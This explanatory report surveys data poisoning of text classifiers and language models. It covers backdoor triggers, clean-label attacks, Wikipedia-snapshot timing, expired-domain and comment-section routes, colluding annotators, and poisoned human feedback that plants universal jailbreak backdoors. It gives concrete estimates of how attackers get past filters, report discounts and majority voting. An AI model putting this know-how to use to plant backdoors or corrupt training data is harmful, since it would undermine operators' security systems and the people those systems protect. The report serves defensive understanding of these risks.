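# Data Poisoning of Text-Processing Systems in Critical Applications

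## What is data poisoning, and which text systems are exposed?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Any system that learns from examples is vulnerable in principle. Text systems are a natural target because much of their training data comes from strangers, through web pages, purchased datasets, paid labellers, and users who press a "report spam" button.

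A company might use a phishing filter that labels each incoming email "phishing" or "legitimate", with the mail server quarantining those labelled "phishing". The filter correctly labels nearly all the emails that the security team sets aside for testing. But it labels any email containing one particular phrase, such as an odd mention of a parking review, as "legitimate", because months earlier somebody slipped emails with that phrase and label into the training data. The security team has no reason to test the phrase, so it doesn't find the fault, and anyone who knows the phrase can send phishing emails straight to the inbox. The phrase is called a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called a backdoor.

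That filter is invented, but Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) built a similar one in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. They trained two small open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to classify computer-security alerts as benign or malicious. Their clean dataset held 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 of them benign. They then added 100 malicious alerts from a user named Alice, all labelled benign, so that about 9% of the examples were poisoned. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test set. When trained on the clean dataset alone, Llama had missed 20% of these alerts and Qwen 71%, so the poisoning affected Llama far more.

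Both poisoned models scored 82.7% overall, against 96% (Llama) and 86% (Qwen) after clean training and about 18% before any training on alerts. A team that compared the poisoned model only with the untrained one would see a large improvement. But a model that answered "benign" to everything would score about 85% on data with that mix of benign and malicious alerts, so 82.7% is weak evidence that the poisoned models still caught malicious alerts from anybody other than Alice. Karlsen and Eilertsen give no separate figure for those alerts, and they acknowledge that real security logs are far messier than their uniform ones. The experiment still shows that a modest number of false labels can make a model associate a name with a verdict.

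### How a text classifier learns its labels

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label or score to a text. To make one, developers collect texts and label each one correctly. A training program feeds the texts through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers test the model on labelled texts held back from training. The model isn't given the reasons for a label, so it learns whatever features of the text go along with that label, and it can rely on a strange phrase as readily as on a forged sender address.

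Most developers now start with a language model that has already been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. They then adapt it to their task in one of two ways.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, task-specific dataset. Developers often use an encoder such as BERT, a fairly small model that turns text into numbers, and add a layer that outputs one of the permitted labels. Larger generative models can be fine-tuned this way too. Karlsen and Eilertsen cut their models' output vocabulary to two tokens, "1" for benign and "2" for malicious, and trained on those alone.

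Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The operator sends a large language model the text with an instruction that lists the labels and perhaps a few worked examples. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on four English benchmarks. The fine-tuned encoders matched and often beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but the encoders beat most of them on genre and topic. Newer language models may have changed the accuracy comparison, but the cost gap gives operators with heavy traffic a reason to keep fine-tuning.

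Exposure depends on whether an operator fine-tunes a model or only prompts it. An operator who fine-tunes depends on both the labelled examples and the original pretraining. One who only prompts has no training set to poison, but relies entirely on data that the model's developer chose and that the operator usually cannot inspect. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) also considers classifiers trained on synthetic data. If a language model writes that data, its faults could pass into the classifier.

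### Where outside data comes in

Pretraining uses more text than any other stage of training, and that text is the least vetted. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights needs about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Developers get this much text by scraping the web, where anyone can post. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion pages as one way attackers could get text into pretraining data.

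Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, and each example has more influence. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically collect fine-tuning data from crowdworkers or open-source contributors and have trouble vetting it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get text into pretraining data, but that attacks on later stages assume access that an ordinary web user lacks.

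Many language models also learn from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The ratings are training data, so a dishonest rater can poison them.

Periodic retraining is another source of exposure, and it matters most for filters. Spam changes from month to month, so operators keep updating their models on recent messages and user reports. This lets an attacker study the model in use, prepare material for the next update and try again. Vassilev and colleagues cite Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal as systems that attackers tried to poison because they learned continuously from new samples.

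An operator may also skip training and download a model that someone else has fine-tuned. Karlsen and Eilertsen describe a scenario in which a security team does this because the downloaded version scores better on a benchmark. NIST's taxonomy classifies a maliciously built model as "model poisoning" because the attacker controls the model and not just some of its data, but the team that installs it faces the same hidden error as it would with poisoned data.

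### What the attacker is after

In an availability attack, the attacker poisons the training data to degrade a model's performance broadly, so that the operator switches it off or stops trusting it. An early example is a 2008 study in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam they had padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues observe that operators can usually detect this damage because ordinary accuracy figures fall.

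Targeted misclassification is harder to notice. The attacker makes the model mislabel particular inputs, or a particular group of them, without altering those inputs, while the model handles the rest as before. For instance, a fraudster might want the model to label one firm's filings as harmless exactly as the firm wrote them.

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to influence the training data and also get the trigger into the text that the finished model will read. In NIST's taxonomy, only backdoor attacks have this double requirement. It is easy to meet for a sender of phishing mail, who writes the email. The Alice experiment falls between a backdoor and targeted misclassification. Her name appears in every alert from her account, so an attacker who took over the account would set off the error without typing anything special.

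Researchers describe a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it still gets right. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. A working backdoor of this type has an attack success rate near 100%, while clean accuracy is unchanged at about 88%. Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy, so a person could find the trigger through testing only by guessing it.

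Backdoors also affect text systems other than large language models. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) demonstrates them on seven classifiers, from old statistical methods such as naive Bayes to BERT and its relative RoBERTa. Eralp and Gürsoy (2026), in *Backdoor attacks in text classification*, likewise report high attack success without loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The Alice experiment left that selectivity in doubt.

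Most of the attacks described so far use false labels, which a careful reader of the training data could spot. Clean-label poisoning does not. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as changing the input while keeping its original label. In the phishing case, the poison would be harmless emails that contain the phrase and that reviewers correctly mark as legitimate. NIST's taxonomy calls this the more realistic assumption wherever an attacker can submit material but somebody else labels it. It is also harder to carry out, because clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes these backdoors as underexplored in text.

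### Attacks that resemble poisoning

News reports and even some specialists use "poisoning" for several attacks that leave the training data alone.

Evasion means disguising an input to a finished model. The attacker looks for something the model already gets wrong, such as a misspelling that a spam filter overlooks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A backdoor can look just like evasion when it is used, since both involve a specially written input, but a backdoor's trigger would do nothing to a model trained on clean data.

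Prompt injection hides instructions in the text that a language model processes. Suppose the operator's prompt asks the model to label an email, and the email contains an instruction to answer "legitimate". The model receives the prompt and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the instruction in the email instead of the operator's. A fine-tuned encoder that can only output scores for fixed labels doesn't take instructions, so an attacker has none to override.

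The hardest case to classify is text planted in documents that a model looks up while answering. Many systems search a document collection for each question and pass the results to the language model, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can edit the collection can change the answers. Researchers often call this "knowledge base poisoning", but NIST's taxonomy places it under indirect prompt injection because the attack doesn't alter the model's training. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, instead counts manipulated knowledge repositories as data poisoning.

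The narrower NIST usage is more helpful to whoever has to repair the system. Deleting a look-up document that contains planted text ends the problem, but if the model learned from the text during training, deleting the source does not fix the model, and the operator has to retrain, repair or replace it. One web page can cause both problems if a crawler collects it for training and a search tool later retrieves it.

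### When a wrong label matters

An application is critical when a model's label triggers or blocks an action, a wrong action is harmful or hard to reverse, and few people check the label first. NIST's glossary has no entry for "critical application". These conditions depend more on how a model is used than on the model itself, so the same classifier may be critical in a hospital but not in a marketing department.

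The security team in Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario meets all of these conditions. It monitors critical infrastructure, and about 90% of its alerts need no follow-up. A model cuts thousands of alerts to a few hundred, and only those go to the better investigative tools. Nobody looks at dismissed alerts again, so nobody complains when the model wrongly dismisses one.

Checking is harder when a system handles many texts, and Valdes Gonzalez notes that classification systems in production may process millions a day. If staff review one email in every thousand at random, and an attacker sends ten that contain the trigger, the chance that a reviewer sees any of them is about 1%.

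The table below sets out six uses where the conditions can hold. Its last column is about motive and does not record attacks.

| System | Usual source of training data | Decision affected | Who would gain from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Past mail, user reports of spam and phishing | Deliver or quarantine a message | Senders of phishing or spam |
| Content moderation | Posts labelled by reviewers, user reports | Remove a post or leave it up | Scammers and propagandists; people who want a rival's posts removed |
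| Patient-message triage | Past messages with urgency labels from staff | How soon a clinician reads a message | A patient seeking faster attention; someone who wants to harm a patient or clinic |
| News-based trading | News archives labelled by annotators or by later price moves | Buy, sell or hold | A trader who knows which stories the model will misread |
| Application screening | Past applications and the decisions on them | Advance or reject an applicant | Applicants, or agents who sell them help |
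| Intelligence sorting | Collected messages, public web text, analysts' labels | Which items reach an analyst | A foreign service or a group under surveillance |

Which attack is practical depends largely on who writes the text that the model will read. Phishers, spammers and job applicants write their own text and can include a trigger whenever they like, so a backdoor suits them. An attacker who wants a stranger's urgent message to a clinic marked as routine usually cannot insert a phrase into it. They would need targeted misclassification, or a trigger that the stranger is likely to use anyway, such as the name of a drug.

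## Who can get poisoned text into data scraped from the web?

Anyone can put text on the web, but it has to get through several steps to enter a training dataset. A crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, has to fetch the page. An extraction program then has to pull the readable text out of the page's code, and the developer's filters have to keep it. The text's inclusion probability is the chance that it gets through all of these steps.

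Researchers neglected this question for years. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) remarked that an enormous literature assumes the attacker can change the training data and studies only the effects. They asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could change the data. Later work on access to training data builds on their measurements.

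Who can poison a dataset depends largely on how it is distributed. Some publishers distribute a stored copy, so everyone who uses the dataset receives the same text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the snapshots of Wikipedia work this way. To poison a stored copy, an attacker needs to control a page only at the moment it is copied. Other publishers distribute a list of web addresses, because the files would take up too much storage or raise copyright or privacy problems. Users then download whatever is at those addresses at the time. An attacker can poison such a dataset years after its publication, but has to hold an address until somebody downloads from it.

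### What outsiders control

The owner of a web page controls all of its text for as long as the site stays up and needs no moderator's approval. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody reviews changes to pages across the open web, and that ordinary pages change so much between crawls that a large change is not a warning sign. However, the crawler may never visit the site, and the filters may remove the page. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues, whose analysis of comment sections is discussed below, measured how often text from a newly built site ends up in the scraped data.

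People who post comments control only part of each page, but they can reach many established sites without running any. Sites may require an account, screen comments for spam or hold them for approval. Once published, a comment stays up until the site's owner or a moderator deletes it. A filter that removes the page from the scraped data also removes the comment.

Wikipedia editors can change text that dataset builders are very likely to use. Other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, and administrators can block the vandal, but an edit that other editors accept can stay for years. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traced the influence on language models of edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that improves the encyclopedia's coverage of animal welfare. The edits were factual, complied with Wikipedia's policies and survived its normal review. The researchers, who have ties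 to animal welfare organisations, do not present this as an attack, and it would be odd to call accurate edits poisoning. But someone with worse motives could use the same route if their text looked acceptable to other editors.

The holder of a domain name leases it, and if they stop paying the registration fee, anyone else can take it over. The new holder controls everything at that web address for as long as they keep paying. Criminals already buy old domains to exploit the trust that people and software still place in them. If a dataset is a list of web addresses that includes the lapsed domain, the buyer doesn't need a crawler to find the page, because the list already directs the dataset's users to it.

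### Changed content behind listed addresses

Carlini and colleagues first studied ten datasets of image links, three of faces and seven of captioned pictures. They used two data centres to look up every linked domain in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar would sell, leaving out those that speculators had already bought.

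At July 2023 prices, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images. Older lists were more exposed. Expired domains held 6.5% of the images in a face dataset from 2010, compared with 0.3% to 0.7% in the LAION collections of 2021 and 2022. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that a buyer could have had for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, so the earliest ones had time to go stale.

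An old list matters only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every request for an image, and logged who sent it. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the files they controlled from one dataset, including at least one from each of the six domains. Even with this strict rule, they recorded more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker in their place could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

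The new owner of a domain can replace an image but not its caption, which is part of the published list. An attacker can get around this by choosing images whose captions already contain the label they want. Carlini and colleagues did this on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each of ten target labels. The model trained on that copy gave the wrong label to six of the ten pictures they had targeted.

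This finding concerns images. A text corpus distributed as stored text is not exposed in the same way, because someone who buys a lapsed domain cannot change copies that already exist. The buyer may get text into the next crawl, but is then in much the same position as any other page owner. The finding would matter directly for text classifiers only where a publisher distributes links to text instead of the text itself, and none of the ten datasets consisted of links to text.

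The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where publishers have left out standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had left them out, including three released after the findings first became public. The reviewers were right that the weakness is easy to describe and has a known remedy, but download figures show that people were still using the unprotected lists. By 2024, the maintainers of six datasets had begun to publish hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader detect a changed file, but checking them remained optional.

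### Edits caught in a Wikipedia snapshot

The study's second target was Wikipedia, where the results do concern text. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site in bulk, so dataset builders use the complete snapshots it offers for download. If an editor removes a malicious sentence an hour after a snapshot is taken, the sentence remains in the data of everyone who trains on that snapshot. An attacker can therefore permanently alter the training data with an edit that lasts only a few minutes, if the snapshot is taken during those minutes.

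Carlini and colleagues found that Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, ran its snapshots so regularly that an outsider could predict roughly when it would copy a given article. To estimate how long a bad edit survives, they studied public edit records rather than making edits of their own, which would have harmed the encyclopedia and its volunteers. They picked out edits from January 2021 to June 2022 whose comments marked them as reversals, and measured how long the edit before each one had stood. About 32% of the reversals came after more than an hour.

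Combining the two, they estimated that malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could have got into the snapshot. The same analysis for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2%, with a range from 0.95% to 25.3%.

The 6.5% is more useful as the average chance that a single malicious edit succeeds, about one in fifteen. Carlini and colleagues used hindsight to choose the timing most favourable to the attacker, which raises the estimate a little, but they also took the cautious end of each uncertain quantity and assumed only one attempt per article, which lowers it. They say that limits on the rate of editing and bans on offending accounts and addresses would probably prevent one person from corrupting a fifteenth of Wikipedia. Rate limits do much less to stop somebody who wants to alter only a handful of articles, and the attacks that matter most for text classifiers are of this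 kind.

How much a poisoned article matters depends on what else is in the training data. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train the encoder BERT. BERT's training is finished, so the danger is to later encoders trained on similar data. Wikipedia is also the source of smaller datasets for particular tasks, such as answering questions and writing biographies. It is a tiny share of the very large collections used to train current language models, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset used for the Olmo 3 models.

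Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt its snapshot system, though apparently for other reasons. At the time of the study, it copied English Wikipedia twice a month. In January 2026 it decided to release files from a new export system and drop the mid-month copy, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its engineers' public task tracker. In another entry, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the engineers gave guaranteed levels of service as their aim, and they did not mention poisoning in either entry.

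The move to monthly copies halves the number of times a year that a bad edit can enter the data, but it doesn't stop a bad edit made on the day of a copy. The new files come with SHA-256 checksums, which let users confirm that their download matches what Wikimedia published (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). The checksums can't reveal a malicious edit that was already in an article when Wikimedia copied it.

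Wikimedia is retiring the old system's files of complete page histories and of all current pages, but its engineers said in January 2026 that they had no plan to remove the file that contains articles without their discussion pages. Developers who want encyclopedic text would most naturally choose that file. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, also offers a machine-learning dataset of English and French articles, updated in May 2026, and developers who use it are also working from a copy. The 6.5% figure applies to the 2022 snapshots, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on the files that developers download now.

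### How many comments would reach the training data?

Common Crawl, a scrape of the public web, supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large, well-known open datasets. An attacker cannot predict which web pages a developer will use, so the approach that Graf and colleagues studied resembles a propaganda campaign, in which the attacker posts similar messages in many places and relies on some of them being included.

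Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability of such comments by breaking it into three conditions and multiplying:

P(inclusion) = P(the page has a comment section) × P(the comment survives text extraction) × P(the page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

For the first factor, they took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 edition of Common Crawl and searched them for the code of known comment systems. They used crawled pages because many sites block crawlers, and comments on those sites would never reach a dataset. They found comment systems on 3.4% of the pages, or roughly 6,200. Most ran on WordPress, the widely used software for blogs and websites.

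To measure the second factor, they replaced the real comments in the stored pages with test messages of about 37 words, each a question and an answer. They then ran the extraction program that the makers of Dolma 3 use. The program removes menus, navigation and other clutter, and sometimes the comment section too. The test message remained in 71.9% of cases.

The last factor is by far the smallest, and it combines several filters. Rule-based filters, which reject pages for reasons such as a blocklisted address, an unusual length or too much repetition, kept 28.8% of the pages. English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier, which scores how useful a page looks as training material, kept 47.1% of the remainder. Multiplying these rates gives 5.5%. A further step that removes duplicate documents made no difference.

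None of these filters is designed to detect poison. They evaluate each page as a whole, so a comment on a well-written English page is likely to pass with it. To check this, Graf and colleagues ran the same pages with their original comments, and 7.2% survived. They do not consider the difference between 7.2% and 5.5% significant. Most of the loss would therefore occur on any page with comments, and developers shouldn't count it as a defence.

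The overall figure is an average over all crawled pages, including the 96.6% that have nowhere to comment, which a real attacker would skip. For a comment already posted on a crawled page, only the second and third factors apply, and their product is about 4%, or one comment in 25.

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. The comparison shows only roughly how much of the web is open to strangers, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of finished documents. More importantly, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments to affect 0.13% of the crawl. A realistic campaign would be much smaller. Using a published estimate of how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs, Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker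 would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. They also trained small models on text of this kind and found that it shifted which of two companies the models favoured.

### Why the true figure could be lower

The calculation does not account for moderation. Spam filters and approval queues can stop a comment before it appears. Graf and colleagues detected comment systems from the code of stored pages, and they acknowledge that this would miss any protection against automated posting that runs on the site's own server. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, they found that 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. If an attacker could post only on pages like those, the inclusion probability would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. This adjustment is rough, because the two counts come from different samples, and a determined attacker could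 open accounts.

The comment estimate also does not account for how long a comment stays up. It starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, but a new comment can only get into a crawl if the crawler returns before a moderator removes it. The Wikipedia estimate includes a measured survival time for bad edits.

Graf and colleagues also did not test on live websites, because poisoned comments could have harmed the people who run and read those sites. They posted only to copies of WordPress on their own machines, set up to allow anonymous comments, and confirmed that the text appeared in both the downloaded page and the extracted version. This shows that poisoned comments can technically get into scraped text, but it cannot show how many site owners would have noticed them.

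The filters all came from one open pipeline. Commercial developers crawl and filter in their own ways and disclose few details, so their inclusion probabilities could be well above or below 0.13%. For any particular model, the figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, a step that the 0.13% figure doesn't account for. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this step by having GPT-4o-mini rephrase several hundred poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages, a meaningless trigger word in 6.7%, and plain claims that one company's product was better than another's in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a serious obstacle to a backdoor that depends on an exact and unusual string, but a much weaker one to an attacker who wants to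 spread an opinion in normal sentences, because rewriting is meant to preserve a page's meaning.

### Why advertisements fail as a route

Anyone who pays an automated ad network can place material on thousands of sites whose owners don't approve each ad, but these ads may not end up in scraped text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

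When a person opens a page, the browser runs a small program, advertising networks hold an auction for the slot, and the winning advertisement appears. Common Crawl saves the page as the server first sends it, before any of this happens, so its copy does not include the advertisement.

Some crawlers run a page's programs as a browser would, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 of the pages with one. Most of the slots now filled, but about three-quarters of them held a frame that loads its content from another site, and text inside such a frame is not part of the page's own text. Only 5.6% of the slots contained readable text within the page. This text was either automatic suggestions from Google or stray program code, and none of it came from an advertiser.

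Ad networks use these frames to separate advertisements from the surrounding page, and the frames protect training data only by accident. The protection is also limited. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner places directly in the page, which can be ordinary text. However, the owner has to agree to each piece, so this material is hard to spread widely.

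### Smaller languages and openly documented datasets

The risk varies by language. Of the 35 other Wikipedias that Carlini and colleagues analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between copies, which makes its snapshots more predictable. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers might seek out languages with fewer moderators, where a bad edit is likely to last longer. But the estimates for Spanish, Danish and Italian were close to the one for English, and those for Slovak and Slovenian were very low. Carlini and colleagues attribute the low estimates to their cautious method, which gives vague results where people edit rarely, so they don't show that those two encyclopedias are safe.

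Developers who work in smaller languages also have less text to choose from, and multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. The multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. An operator who fine-tunes an encoder of this type inherits its exposure to poisoned Wikipedia text.

Graf and colleagues expect a similar imbalance for comments, because a smaller language has less text to dilute them. A thousand poisoned pages would be 0.01% of a corpus of ten million documents, but only 0.00001% of one with ten billion. The smaller corpus helps the attacker to the extent that the effect depends on the share of poisoned text and not just the amount. Nobody has measured how many comments would get through in these languages. The 0.13% estimate does not apply to them, because the pipeline it is based on discards most pages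 that are not in English.

Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb are openly documented datasets. Their developers disclose the sources and share the programs they use to select text, so an attacker can learn which sites each dataset draws on and what kind of page the filters keep. Graf and colleagues raise this concern but leave open how much such knowledge would help in practice. The same openness made their analysis possible, and it lets anyone search the finished text for signs of tampering. Outsiders can't analyze or search a closed dataset in this way, though its developer may be collecting from the same public pages.

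## Who can poison data that is bought, labelled by others or supplied by users?

Unlike someone who posts poisoned text on the web, an attacker who supplies data to a particular organisation can often choose which model will learn from it, because they know what the organisation's classifier does and may know when the organisation retrains it. Specialised classifiers may therefore be easier to reach than large general models, even though far more people can post on the web than can label a bank's emails.

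Part of the reason is that these datasets are often small. If a company trains a phishing filter on 20,000 labelled emails, a contractor who labels 1,000 of them controls 5% of the dataset, and the company will probably use nearly all of that work. By contrast, only about one comment in 25 on a crawled page would get through the filters that Graf and colleagues tested. The labels in a small dataset also come from fewer people, sometimes one per text, so there may be nobody to contradict a false one. If software retrains the phishing filter automatically, false labels can take effect before anyone reads them.

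Poisoning a small dataset may take as many examples as poisoning a large one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. An attacker therefore has an advantage if they can insert enough examples. Souly and colleagues add that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this route less than poisoning the web.

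### Users whose reports and ratings become labels

Anyone with an account can usually report a message as phishing or mark one in the spam folder as legitimate. If the provider trains on these reports, each one serves as a label for the message. Providers can limit the number of reports per account, give less weight to reports from new accounts and look for accounts that act together. They can also trace a report to an account, but they may not be able to identify the person behind it if the account was opened with false details.

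Suppose an email provider retrains its phishing filter every week on 20,000 genuine reports. An attacker controls 400 accounts, sends phishing emails to all of them, and has each account mark five as legitimate. The false share of the reports is then:

2,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 9%

A limit on reports per account would not help, because five a week is normal. But if the provider counts each report from a new account as one tenth of a report, and the genuine reports all come from established accounts, the false share falls to:

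200 / (20,000 + 200) ≈ 1%

A patient attacker can undo this protection by opening the accounts months earlier, using them for ordinary mail and filing accurate reports until they gain full weight. The false share then returns to 9%. If only half of the accounts have aged, it is about 5%. Waiting takes effort, since somebody has to keep 400 accounts looking normal, and it gives the provider longer to notice what they have in common. The discount also has a drawback for the provider, because it reduces the influence of honest new customers.

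Even with a 1% share overall, false reports may dominate a single subject. Suppose all the false reports concern fake parking fines, but only 100 of the genuine ones do. At one tenth of their normal weight, the false reports still outweigh the genuine ones on that subject by two to one. A provider that monitors only the overall share could miss this.

Retraining on reports also creates a feedback loop, since the filter's labels determine which messages people see and can report. If false reports let phishing through, some honest recipients will report it, which pushes the next update towards the right label. Errors may last longer when false reports get a legitimate newsletter blocked, because its subscribers may never see the messages they would need to mark as legitimate.

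Developers of language models also collect ratings from the public. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers, which the model later learns from. The attacker can ask the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvote the false one. Hillel and colleagues simulated 200 such ratings in a training set of 2,000 for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an imaginary animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

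The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False claims about the animal and false financial news had no effect on these answers with up to 5,000 training examples, even when 40% were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure computer code, however, appeared in 60% of answers after only 200 poisoned examples, perhaps because the model could already write it. The multiple-choice results may be a better guide to how vulnerable a classifier is, because a classifier also chooses from a fixed list, but Hillel and colleagues did not test classification.

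The researchers present this as something a single user could do, but it takes hundreds of ratings that all push the same way, and a provider could notice that many from one account. They could not test the safeguards in commercial systems. The effect also depended on the training method. With a second common method, the false choice appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice questions.

### Paid annotators and the firms that hire them

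Annotators label text for money, either as employees of a specialist firm or through crowdsourcing platforms that split the work into small tasks. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes someone who can change the labels but not the texts as the most realistic kind of dishonest annotator. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses the same kind of attacker mathematically. Such a person cannot insert a trigger, but could mislabel every email that mentions a certain bank.

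A common check is to have several people label each text and take the majority answer. Suppose three annotators label each text and a share p of the workforce is colluding. If the platform assigns the work at random, the chance that colluders form a majority on any one text is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

This is about 0.7% if 5% of the workforce colludes, compared with 5% if only one person labels each text. The calculation fails if workers can choose their own tasks. Hershkovitz notes that malicious annotators can select which items to label and hide their false labels among accurate ones. A few colluders who look for emails about one bank could form the majority on many of them. Another common check, hidden test questions with known answers, mostly catches careless workers, since a colluder can answer honestly on every subject except the targeted one.

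Annotators are easier to trace than web commenters. The platform pays them and can record who assigned each label, so an operator who suspects one annotator can remove all of that person's work. The record is less useful if the annotator has sold or shared the account.

How often annotators act maliciously is unknown. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, and infers, rather than shows by experiment, that 3% to 5% of annotators working together could significantly alter a model. The research shows that poor work gets through, but it is little guide to how many people would collude, because careless answers tend to scatter rather than all push the model the same way. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned feedback for image generators, acknowledges that the attacker's access to annotators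 is a premise, "not a verifiable fact".

Outsiders can get into a labelling firm through software that the firm didn't write, and a break-in could expose many customers at once. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a security breach in spring 2026. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, the breach began with an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. Hackers posted samples of what they claimed to have stolen, including internal messages. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* raised the possibility that the data's integrity had been damaged, but neither outlet reported evidence that anyone had altered the data.

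### Poisoned human feedback

The best-known experiment on dishonest annotators concerns the ratings used to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. Developers usually use these ratings to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the annotators would, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. They altered part of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Poisoning 0.5% of the examples (212 conversations) reduced the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the word from about 75% to 44%, which means it scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time. Its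 accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same, even when 10% of the examples were poisoned.

The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt. In the second stage the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator can no longer choose or label anything. The backdoor appeared reliably only when about 5% of the examples were poisoned, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical. Poisoning 3% was enough if the developer trained for twice as long or the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic.

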